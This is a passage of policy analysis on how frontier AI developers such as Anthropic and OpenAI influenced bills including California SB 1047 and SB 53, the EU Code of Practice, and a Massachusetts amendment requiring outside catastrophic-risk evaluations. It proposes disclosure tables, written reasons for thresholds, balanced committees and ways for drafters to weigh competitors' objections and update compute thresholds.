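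Anthropic mainly wanted the state to stop supervising the content of safety plans. Each developer would write and publish its own plan, and the state would punish false statements about it. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the next version of the bill to 19 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The final wording is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and Anthropic (2024) gave its own account of the changes in a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August. Together they allow this comparison:

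| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but a new Board of Frontier Models would approve a state agency's regulations |
| Let that agency raise the compute threshold | The agency could set the threshold from 2027, and the definition did not limit it to increases |
| Let developers decide what their safety plans contain | Partly adopted: developers chose their methods, but plans had to cover listed subjects such as testing and shutdowns |
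| Before any harm, enforce only against missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Partly adopted: the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Have developers publish a redacted plan | Adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Over $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
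| Remove the catch-all from the definition of critical harm | Not adopted |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |

Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but was not certain.

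The sequence and Wiener's statement are good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, but not that the bill was tailored to it, because the main changes gave every developer more freedom to write its own plan. Anthropic already had such a plan, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A stronger criticism is that the changes weakened the bill by removing a specialised regulator and much of the state's power to act before a disaster. Anthropic answered that the state ran a substantial risk of choosing the wrong standards while safety methods were still a research problem. It said it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own policy to a product launch.

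The fine-tuning request could have affected competitors unequally. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and another company spends $40 million and 5 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning it. Under the final bill, the result is a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it takes on a developer's duties. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company would not have taken on those duties until it spent $100 million. Anthropic wanted to spare smaller companies, but the original developer might then have been responsible for more of what others did to its model. That matters most to a company like Meta, which has published models for anyone to alter.

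Anthropic also asked the legislature to delete a section requiring uniform prices for computing and AI models, and no such rule appears in the official summary of the final bill. Anthropic called the section unrelated to catastrophic risk, a sound reason to leave it out of a safety bill. But deleting it could still affect competition. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing, and a smaller lab without such partners might have benefited from uniform prices.

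A reviewer could easily misread the match between Anthropic's request for 15 days and California's later law. SB 1047 kept the 72-hour limit, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, but a year later SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested. The EU's AI Act, published 11 days before Anthropic's letter, also set a general 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. California's drafters could have taken the number from either source, or from somewhere else.

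### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of developers' duties to a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the California report, was a vice-chair, so where the Code resembles Californian policy, a reviewer can't assume that the two were developed independently.

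Nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the drafts. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, because the Code was mainly addressed to them. The Commission's AI Office said it would keep the other participants informed, for example by sharing minutes. Campaign groups complained that the workshops gave providers better access than everyone else. They did, but separate meetings also let companies explain technical details that they wouldn't discuss in front of hundreds of people, including their competitors.

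The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues say the Code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The March draft did move risks such as large-scale discrimination to a list that developers could choose to consider. The final Code partly reversed this by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. But it names only four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

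The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in the March draft to ten in the final text, partly because the chairs merged some of them. The count is therefore a poor measure of how strict the Code is. A better comparison would follow each duty from draft to draft and note who asked for each change. Readers can trace the duties through the published drafts, but the drafts don't attribute individual changes to particular participants, so identifying who asked for them is mostly guesswork.

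More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

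Kaplan's objection was about the Commission's legal authority and would apply even if the Code matched no company's practice, so it doesn't support a charge that the chairs wrote the Code around a competitor. The signatures don't rule that out either, since companies may sign an imperfect code to improve relations with a regulator. Mistral's signature is more informative because Mistral also publishes open-weight models, so at least one such developer thought it could comply.

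A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance by other adequate means. This protects Meta if the Code contains an unnecessary detail. But refusing to sign makes more work for Meta, because it has to build its own case instead of using the Code's ready-made way to prove compliance.

### Disclosing who supplied the wording

Anyone can trace SB 1047's amendments because Anthropic's letters are public. Drafters can make such tracing routine by attaching to each version of a bill a short table of the substantial changes, who proposed them and any text the drafters copied. For the 15-day limit in SB 53, an entry could list Anthropic's letter, the EU rule and anyone else who had suggested the figure. The reviewer would then know whom to ask for evidence. The $1 billion spending test in the FRONTIER Act bill also needs an entry, as its source is still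 unknown.

The table should include suggestions made in meetings and by telephone, or companies will stop putting their requests in writing. It should also identify a trade association's members and a nonprofit's main funders when either supplies wording, because a company can ask one of them to submit text on its behalf. Keeping these records takes staff time and may make some people less candid. Drafters can limit the loss of candor by keeping security details and trade secrets confidential while still naming the company and the clause.

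Publishing a list of meetings would be easier but much less useful, because it would not show what anyone requested. One person interviewed for *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. Most interviewees doubted that transparency requirements alone would curb companies' influence, so someone still has to read the table and challenge the drafter.

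### Written reasons for each number

For every numerical limit, a drafter should be able to explain in about a page what harm it addresses, what evidence supports it, and which developers would be covered at half and at twice the figure. Disclosure would show that Anthropic had asked for 15 days, and the drafter would have to explain in writing why 15 is better than three or seven.

The exercise also catches mistakes. SB 1047 defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a derivative nor a new covered model, even if the fine-tuning had removed its safeguards. The drafters presumably meant to include cheap modifications, and anyone asked to explain the $10 million figure would probably have noticed the mistake.

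The Environmental Protection Agency did something similar for its 1979 scrubber rule by publishing projections of costs and emissions under different standards, so critics and defenders could argue about the same figures. California had a partial equivalent for SB 53, which enacted recommendations from the governor's expert working group, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group's report explains why developers should disclose their safety practices, but it gives only general advice on thresholds and doesn't justify the bill's $500 million threshold.

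Writing reasons takes time and gives opponents something to attack in court. Dickinson warns that agencies with too many procedural duties avoid making rules and turn to informal guidance, which is harder for the public to challenge. That is a good argument for keeping the reasons short and requiring them only where a number determines who is covered or what they must do. In an emergency, a drafter could publish the number first and the reasons within 60 days.

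### Balanced committees

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, requires committees to balance the interests of their members. Under its usual test, no category of members may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on other committees.

On a 15-member committee, the limit allows developers at most five seats. If approval takes ten votes, the other ten members can adopt a standard that all five developers oppose. With six seats, the developers could block it. A limit on committee seats would not have been enough in *Allied Tube*, where the steel companies recruited new voters for a larger meeting. The limit therefore has to apply wherever the decisive vote takes place.

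A limit on developers as a group also doesn't stop one of them from dominating. Anthropic could hold one of the five seats while a customer, a cloud company that has invested in it and an academic whose research it funds sit in other categories. The rules should give each company and its affiliates a single shared vote, make members declare who pays them, and let the public challenge how the committee classifies members. They should also reserve a seat for a developer of open-weight models if the standard will apply to such models.

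This may leave the committee short of expertise, since many people who understand frontier models work for developers or used to. Members without an employer behind them may also need to be paid. The California Senate voted 31 to 7 for SB 813, which would have panels of AI experts, academics and government officials write voluntary standards, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. A developer's employee could qualify as an "AI expert", so the balance of such a panel depends on how that term is defined.

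### Staff who can check what companies claim

Anthropic told California that a 72-hour deadline would distract people dealing with an incident. A drafter without technical help can't check that claim. An engineer on the drafter's staff could ask several developers for timelines of past incidents and see how long they took to establish the basic facts. If most needed two days, 72 hours would be reasonable. If most needed ten days, the drafter could require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report later.

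The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire staff who are able to test frontier models. But these people are expensive, and many come from developers or will later work for one. The government has to pay them enough to stay, and it also has to prevent them from working on rules that affect a recent or prospective employer.

Letting industry pay for the staff is cheaper but brings back the original problem. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* describes industry-funded positions for technical specialists in government. One interviewee said that technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because the experts notice unworkable ideas or because they share the industry's assumptions. An office whose only expert is paid by industry will have trouble telling which.

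### A competition review

Even an honest drafter with good technical advice may not notice that a safety clause helps one company. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a checklist for finding such effects. It covers whether a rule limits the number or range of suppliers, their ability to compete, their incentive to compete, or customers' choices and information. If a rule does any of these, the next step is a fuller review to look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose.

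Some of the detailed questions fit frontier AI closely, including whether a rule raises some suppliers' costs relative to others', especially by treating established firms differently from new ones, and whether it sets quality standards that give some suppliers an advantage. The invented clause requiring 40 outside specialists for 30 days would do both.

In a review of four sectors of the Greek economy, including retail and tourism, the OECD recommended changes to 329 provisions. Most were old rules with observable effects. The effects of a frontier AI rule are harder to predict, and a competition official may undervalue protection against a disaster that has never happened. Competition reviewers should therefore be able to demand an explanation or an alternative, but not to veto a safety requirement. They should also review deletions, such as the removal of SB 1047's pricing section.

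### Why drafters still have to hear developers

Developers can reasonably object that these safeguards will leave the drafting to people who have never trained a model. Outsiders might miss the kinds of problems Anthropic described in its July letter. A training run can last several months, Anthropic wrote, so a developer can't describe every later test precisely before the run begins. Anthropic also warned that one reading of the bill would stop outside testers from examining a model until someone had tested it.

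Drafters had good reason to listen to both points. But both are facts about how developers work, and a drafter can accept them without accepting the company's proposed wording. For instance, drafters could address the training-run problem by requiring a general plan before training and a detailed one before release, instead of leaving the content entirely to the developer.

Hearing developers first is also risky, because the first proposal tends to shape the rest of the discussion. Another interviewee in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* thought that the stage before drafting might be the most important, and that powerful companies could be more involved in it than others. The drafter should therefore write down the harm the rule is meant to prevent before asking companies how to prevent it, then put the same questions to at least two developers with different methods and to someone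 who works for neither. If only one developer has relevant experience, the drafter may have to rely on that developer and should say so in the written reasons.

### Open and private drafts

Circulating a draft privately lets a legislator test an idea on a few experts and drop it if it is bad, without having to defend it in public. It also lets companies explain a security weakness without revealing it to attackers.

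The disadvantage is that the people who receive a private draft may all miss the same problem, or benefit from it. Anthropic, for example, did not promise to revise the AEGIS draft's preemption clauses until the text had leaked and outside critics had attacked them. An excluded competitor might find other faults that neither Anthropic nor the safety groups had reason to look for.

An open process doesn't give everyone an equal voice. Individuals wrote most of the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages that Tran and colleagues collected. A company with a policy department can submit a detailed legal analysis of every draft, while a small lab may have two weeks to find someone who can read the draft. Drafters can help by publishing a plain summary of each change, allowing at least 30 days for comments on a full draft, and paying for independent technical advice for groups that couldn't otherwise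 take part.

Late amendments need particular attention. The last amended version of SB 1047 is dated 22 August 2024, and the Assembly passed the bill six days later by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). A large company's lawyers could review the thresholds and definitions in that time, but it was too short for a thorough public review.

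A sensible compromise is to allow private discussion of early ideas but publish the text, with a list of everyone who has seen it, well before the first committee vote. Any later change to a number or definition would need its own entry in the disclosure table and at least a week for comments, unless the legislature publicly declared an emergency.

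## Weighing competitors' objections to a specification

The best-informed comments on a legislature's published draft often come from the companies it would cover, all of which have money at stake. Oracle's two protests to the Government Accountability Office showed that a self-interested complaint can be right or wrong. The reviewer therefore has to judge an objection by what it reveals about the text.

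### A procedure for sorting objections

A reviewer can put each objection through five steps:

1. Identify the clause it concerns, and ask the objector if this isn't clear.
2. Write down the cost the objector claims, who would pay it and what evidence there is.
3. Check whether the objector's alternative would achieve the purpose of the clause.
4. Test the alternative for tailoring in the same way as the original.
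5. List any claims about motive separately, noting which facts in them a document could confirm.

Developer B might send three letters about the invented clause requiring 40 specialists to test a model for 30 days. In the first, B says Developer A wrote the clause to drive it out of business. In the second, B says hiring 25 more specialists would cost it $3 million a year. In the third, B says its smaller team does more testing in total than A's, and asks the drafter to replace the headcount with a minimum number of specialist-days.

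All three letters may be true. The first is a reason to check who supplied the wording, but it doesn't identify what to change. The second helps the drafter estimate B's burden but doesn't show whether a smaller team would miss a danger. Only the third makes a claim the drafter can test, for instance by having both teams examine the same model.

Some good objections come without an alternative. If two deadlines conflict, a company only has to point this out. A small developer may notice a real problem but have no one who can draft a solution, in which case the drafter should look for a solution. But a company that wants to delete a duty should show that the harm is unlikely, that the duty wouldn't reduce it, or that another rule already deals with it.

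### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026, a Massachusetts Senate committee added rules for large frontier developers to an economic development bill. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, the committee's draft required safety frameworks but left the question of outside auditors to a commission. A week later, an amendment offered by Senator Rush turned outside reviews into a duty. Under the text in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a large frontier developer would have to:

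- publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days;
- hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with most of its other duties;
- hire at least one third party to evaluate its models' catastrophic risks, within 30 days of publishing each risk report and in any event at least once every 120 days.

The evaluators would assess each risk themselves, including any that comes from a model's ability to automate AI research, and say where they disagreed with the developer's report. The developer would have to give them access to its most capable models and to unredacted documents, and they would publish their findings. The developer could hire several evaluators to cover different risks.

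Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that no other American state required reviews of catastrophic risk as often as the Massachusetts proposal would, and that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, wrote that it would raise safety standards while letting innovation continue.

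OpenAI said the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared. It also wanted states to follow a uniform standard based on the Illinois law, which requires an annual audit. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, said inconsistency between states "just means confusion". In August letters to legislators, OpenAI warned of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google also opposed the AI provisions, but reports didn't give its reasons, so a drafter would have to ask Google for them.

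### Checking OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI objects that the amendment would cause delay, but the amendment doesn't make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Any delay would have to come from the time staff spend working with evaluators. If 30 employees spent two weeks on each of three evaluations a year, that would be 180 weeks of work, or about three and a half full-time jobs. A large developer could easily staff this, but releases might still be delayed if those 30 people were the only ones who could approve them. OpenAI could support its claim with records of the staff time it spent on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

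A model that finds security flaws for defenders can usually find them for attackers too, so exempting all cybersecurity models would be a mistake. If evaluations seriously delayed the release of urgent defensive tools, the drafter could let a developer release such a tool first and postpone its evaluation by a few weeks.

The complaint about inconsistency is weaker, because a developer can comply with both laws. If the two annual compliance audits overlap, Massachusetts could accept a report written for Illinois as long as it covers the same subjects.

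OpenAI offered the Illinois audit as an alternative, but it serves a different purpose. Fowler compared that audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart, which fairly describes how much more work the evaluation involves. However, the Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass while its model remained dangerous. Massachusetts would require a similar audit anyway. Senator Barry Finegold said in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) that the rules were meant to prevent catastrophic risk. Replacing the evaluations with a second compliance audit would do little to prevent it.

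### How often to evaluate

OpenAI would have had a better case if it had asked for annual evaluations of risk. How much protection that would sacrifice depends on how often developers release models. At the pace of Google's Gemini 4 releases, an annual evaluation could miss several new models for months. The simplest alternative to a fixed schedule is to evaluate each significantly more capable model soon after its release:

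| Rule | Evaluations a year if a new model comes every 90 days | Evaluations a year if a new model comes every 360 days | Longest wait for a new model's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 1 | 365 days |
| Every 120 days | 3 | 3 | 120 days |
| Within 30 days of each new model | 4 | 1 | 30 days |

The last rule costs the faster developer four times as much as the slower one, while a fixed schedule costs them the same. The difference may be reasonable, because the faster developer creates more unexamined models. But an old model can become more dangerous when people find new ways to use it, so the drafter might combine the last rule with an annual evaluation for every developer.

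An objector's alternative can also be tailored to the objector's own practice. In the earlier cost example, each assessment costs $6 million. A developer that already commissions one a year would pay nothing extra under an annual rule, but $12 million more a year under a rule requiring three. If it argues for the annual rule, it is asking for a requirement that matches what it already does, even if the reasons it gives are about start-ups or confusion. The drafter should ask the developer why one assessment is enough, and ask supporters of the current text why three are necessary.

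Anthropic's support needs the same scrutiny. The amendment uses the term "risk report", as Anthropic does for its own documents. METR has reviewed the section of one of those reports on automating AI research, a subject the amendment requires evaluators to cover. These matches suggest that Anthropic would find the duty familiar, but they don't show that the details are unnecessary. A legislator worried about catastrophic risk has good reasons to want both a report and an outside opinion of it. The reason for the 120-day limit is less obvious, so the drafter should compare it with the dates of Anthropic's reports and reviews.

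The schedule also has a problem that is not among the reported objections. Suppose a developer updates its risk report every 180 days, and an evaluation has to begin within 30 days of each report. Evaluations for consecutive reports would then begin at least 150 days apart, so the developer would need another one in between to meet the 120-day limit. That makes four evaluations a year instead of three. At $6 million each, the fourth would cost Firm B another 1% of its revenue and Firm A another 0.03%. The drafter could avoid this by using the same interval for reports and evaluations.

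The starting dates also conflict. A developer that had already counted as large for 180 days would come under the evaluation duty on 1 January 2027, so its first evaluation could be due by 1 May. But its first risk report would not be due until 180 days after the act took effect. If the act took effect in early January, the evaluator might have to review a report that the developer had until July to write. Any company could point out this problem without proposing an alternative or explaining its motives.

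### What happened to the Massachusetts bill

The House had passed its own version of the bill 148 to 2. On 30 July it rejected the Senate's text, and the two chambers appointed a six-member conference committee that included Finegold, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). Governor Maura Healey had not included the AI rules in her original proposal, so supporters of the rules still had to persuade her and the House.

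The bill was still in the committee in mid-November, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026), and legislators had until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text and vote on it. A reporter at the State House told NEPM that the public knew little about how the negotiations were going. If the committee changes 120 days to a year, the drafters should explain why, because outsiders won't otherwise be able to tell whether the change came from OpenAI's letters, the cost or an unrelated bargain over housing.

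### Illinois SB 3444

OpenAI and Anthropic reversed roles over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit liability for developers that publish a safety framework. OpenAI backed the limit and Anthropic opposed it.

The limit on damages deserves the most scrutiny. It would mainly hurt people who could no longer recover their full losses from a developer, and it could also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. With full liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected damages by $10 million a year, so it is worth buying. If the law limited damages to, say, $100 million, the reduction would be only $1 million. The safeguard would then cost the developer more than it saved, and the developer would have reason to buy it only if it also valued its reputation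 or the lives at risk.

The legislature had another way to get developers to publish frameworks: SB 315, which both companies supported, requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Supporters of SB 3444 would therefore need a separate reason for limiting liability, such as the risk that unlimited damages would keep useful models off the market. If that is the concern, a drafter could consider compulsory insurance, which would make a developer's costs more predictable and still compensate victims.

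The limit would suit every developer that already publishes a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it looks more like a rule that is too weak for all of them than one tailored to OpenAI. Anthropic opposed a clause that would have protected it, which makes simple self-interest a less convincing explanation. But it could still gain from full liability if it expected its competitors to face more claims. The drafter doesn't need to settle Anthropic's motives, because the effect on victims is the same either way.

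### David Sacks's charges against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. In a public statement that month, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

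Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators. An opinion column on Townhall quotes him as telling the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also said that METR was not independent of Anthropic. If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". In his November essay, Amodei again denied wanting to hold back small companies.

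A reviewer can separate the charges like this:

| Charge | What to check |
|---|---|
| The rules harm start-ups | The coverage threshold, and the cost to the smallest company above it |
| The companies want to form a cartel | Any antitrust exemption, and which discussions it allows |
| METR is not independent | The rules on evaluators' funding, and METR's own disclosures |
| Anthropic's aim is regulatory capture | No clause can settle this |

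Amodei's answer about start-ups is right about the direct costs of SB 53, but not necessarily about the indirect ones. His point about customers is a claim about motive, like Sacks's, and deserves no more weight than Sacks's does.

The antitrust charge deserves attention because competitors who agree on how fast to develop products may well restrict competition, even when they have a good reason. According to the column, Amodei wrote that it would help, "for antitrust reasons", if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. A waiting period set by law wouldn't require an agreement between companies. If a bill includes an antitrust exemption, the drafter can limit it to safety matters, have an official attend the discussions and require a public record of what the companies agreed.

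The Massachusetts amendment names no evaluator. It would require every evaluator, including METR and any competitor, to tell the attorney general who funds it and what other work it does for the developer. These disclosures wouldn't resolve the dispute over METR's independence, but they would give the state some of the facts it needs to do so.

In his column, Erick Erickson adds that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability, which he says would cost Anthropic money. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which is evidence against the suggestion that it wants audits to replace liability. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino also said, in a statement quoted on thezvi, that the company's draft federal bill would preserve state liability law. Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, which is another reason to check its facts elsewhere.

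### Preemption

A company that dislikes a clause in a state's law can ask Congress to override it rather than ask the state to amend it. Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed, PYMNTS reported. But the proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), this ban would cover the core of Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill with the usual compute and revenue thresholds.

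In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". A drafter can't tell from those words what to change. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, so an objection can succeed politically even if it is useless for improving the text.

In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states made a more useful objection to the federal discussion draft. They named a specific provision, the three-year freeze on state AI laws, and warned that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Congress could respond by listing the state laws that would survive, or by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further. For example, if a federal law required one outside review a year, Massachusetts could keep its 120-day rule under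 a minimum but not under a law that displaced all state rules on the subject.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was working on a version that would displace only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A federal minimum would protect stronger state laws, but it wouldn't stop a state from tailoring one of them to a company.

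A reviewer should read a company's state and federal proposals together. Anthropic, for example, praised the Massachusetts evaluations in the summer, but its federal draft, leaked in October, would have displaced state laws on outside evaluation. Anthropic says states should act while there is no federal standard, so supporting both isn't necessarily inconsistent. Still, a state that adopted the evaluation clause partly on Anthropic's advice could have lost it under Anthropic's bill. Cimino later said that the company would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

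### Rival proposals, election money and lawsuits

Rival proposals can be more useful than complaints because they contain alternatives. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own post in November 2026. Trahan's revised bill also competes with Anthropic's draft. Lau and colleagues report that the bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. A reviewer should compare these proposals duty by duty and ask what each proposal would change for its sponsor. A bill with stricter incident reporting may have a weaker audit, so adopting the whole bill because one part is better could bring in another company's preferred wording.

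The companies and their executives have also spent money on elections. Brockman is a backer of Leading the Future, a political group that wants a national framework instead of separate state laws and announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterm elections but later withdrew $25 million, according to a reporter quoted on thezvi.

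Mowshowitz took Meta's withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing influence. Meta may have had another reason, such as doubts about how the groups were spending its money. Either way, a drafter can't judge from a donation whether 120 days is too short. But knowing about the donation can help a reviewer decide which amendments to examine, for instance if a legislator supported by one company proposes a new threshold just before a vote.

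Lawsuits can change what developers are allowed to do, even without a new rule. The eight states suing OpenAI have asked the court to stop its testing of advanced models, and to bar it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that those models share human values. The plaintiffs are states, not competitors objecting to a specification, but an order that bound only OpenAI would give its competitors time to catch up, even if they lacked the same safeguards. If the court finds a danger that other developers also create, legislators should consider a rule that covers them too.

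### When competitors agree

When two fierce competitors support the same clause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with SB 315, their agreement is decent evidence that the clause doesn't favour one of them much over the other. It is little evidence of how the clause would affect smaller developers, which may have had no part in the discussion.

Suppose Firms A and E, each with $20 billion in annual revenue, both support a rule that evaluators may examine models only in a secure facility owned by the developer. If the facility costs $15 million, A and E each pay 0.075% of their annual revenue, while Firm B, with $600 million in revenue, pays 2.5%. A and E may sincerely want the security and also be happy to see B struggle. The drafter could let B rent a facility or use one run by the government, which would protect the models just as well at a lower cost.

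Support from groups that don't sell AI can be better evidence. Encode and the Secure AI Project joined Anthropic in supporting the Massachusetts proposal. Nathan Calvin of Encode later attacked Anthropic's federal draft, so his organisation doesn't simply back whatever the company wants. Before relying on such a group, a reviewer should still find out who funds it and ask it for the same evidence about the clause that a competitor would have to provide.

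## Deciding who may move the line, and in which direction

Even a compute threshold that no competitor objects to now will cover different companies in two years, because developers keep changing how much compute they use and how much capability they get from it. Someone therefore needs the power to change the threshold, and the limits on that power determine which companies could gain from lobbying.

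### Why a fixed line drifts

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take this much in two years:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer could by then build a model as dangerous as the ones the drafters had in mind and stay far below a 10^26 threshold. How quickly this happens depends on the rate of improvement:

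| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Researchers have defended rates across this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds a rate of 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. The threefold estimate comes from earlier models and covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, while MIRI's also includes the later stages that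 refine a model.

These estimates are fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the true rate is several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how carelessly extrapolating a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart to a full year could produce a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

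The rate of improvement may also differ between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement comes from methods that help more as a training run gets larger. If so, a small developer may not get the full improvement, and an official who applied an average rate to everyone would lower the threshold too far.

Meanwhile, the most compute-intensive models use about five times as much training compute each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. To keep up, a law meant to cover only frontier models would have to raise a 10^26 threshold to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years, while a law meant to cover every model capable of a particular harm would have to cut it to about 1.1 × 10^25, if the threefold rate is right. The two results are 225 times apart, so a reviewer has to know a threshold's purpose to tell which way it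 should move. Better defences would change the second calculation. If hospitals and power companies fixed the flaws that a 2026 model can exploit, the same model might no longer be dangerous in 2028.

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law & AI calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". Legislators often use a proxy that is easier to measure than the thing they care about, and the rule fails when the proxy stops tracking the rule's purpose. The rule can be overinclusive, covering things its purpose gives no reason to cover, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover. The institute expects compute thresholds to become both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after they take effect, because more developers can afford to cross the line while models below it become more capable.

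One of the article's examples is the American limit on exporting supercomputers, which was set in millions of theoretical operations per second and stood at 195 in 1991. Faster computers soon became common abroad, so the limit cost American manufacturers sales without keeping the machines from anyone. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no number would have worked, but the government kept the measure until 2006. An official who can change a threshold's value but not what it measures may also be left with a measure that no longer works.

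### Four powers to update

| Rule or proposal | Who changes the threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years; 180 days' notice |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after recommendations from the Department of Technology | Either | Recommendations every year, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
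| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Either | When technological change makes it necessary |
| Anthropic's framework | Not settled; a government agency reviews the criteria | Not specified | Review at least once a year |

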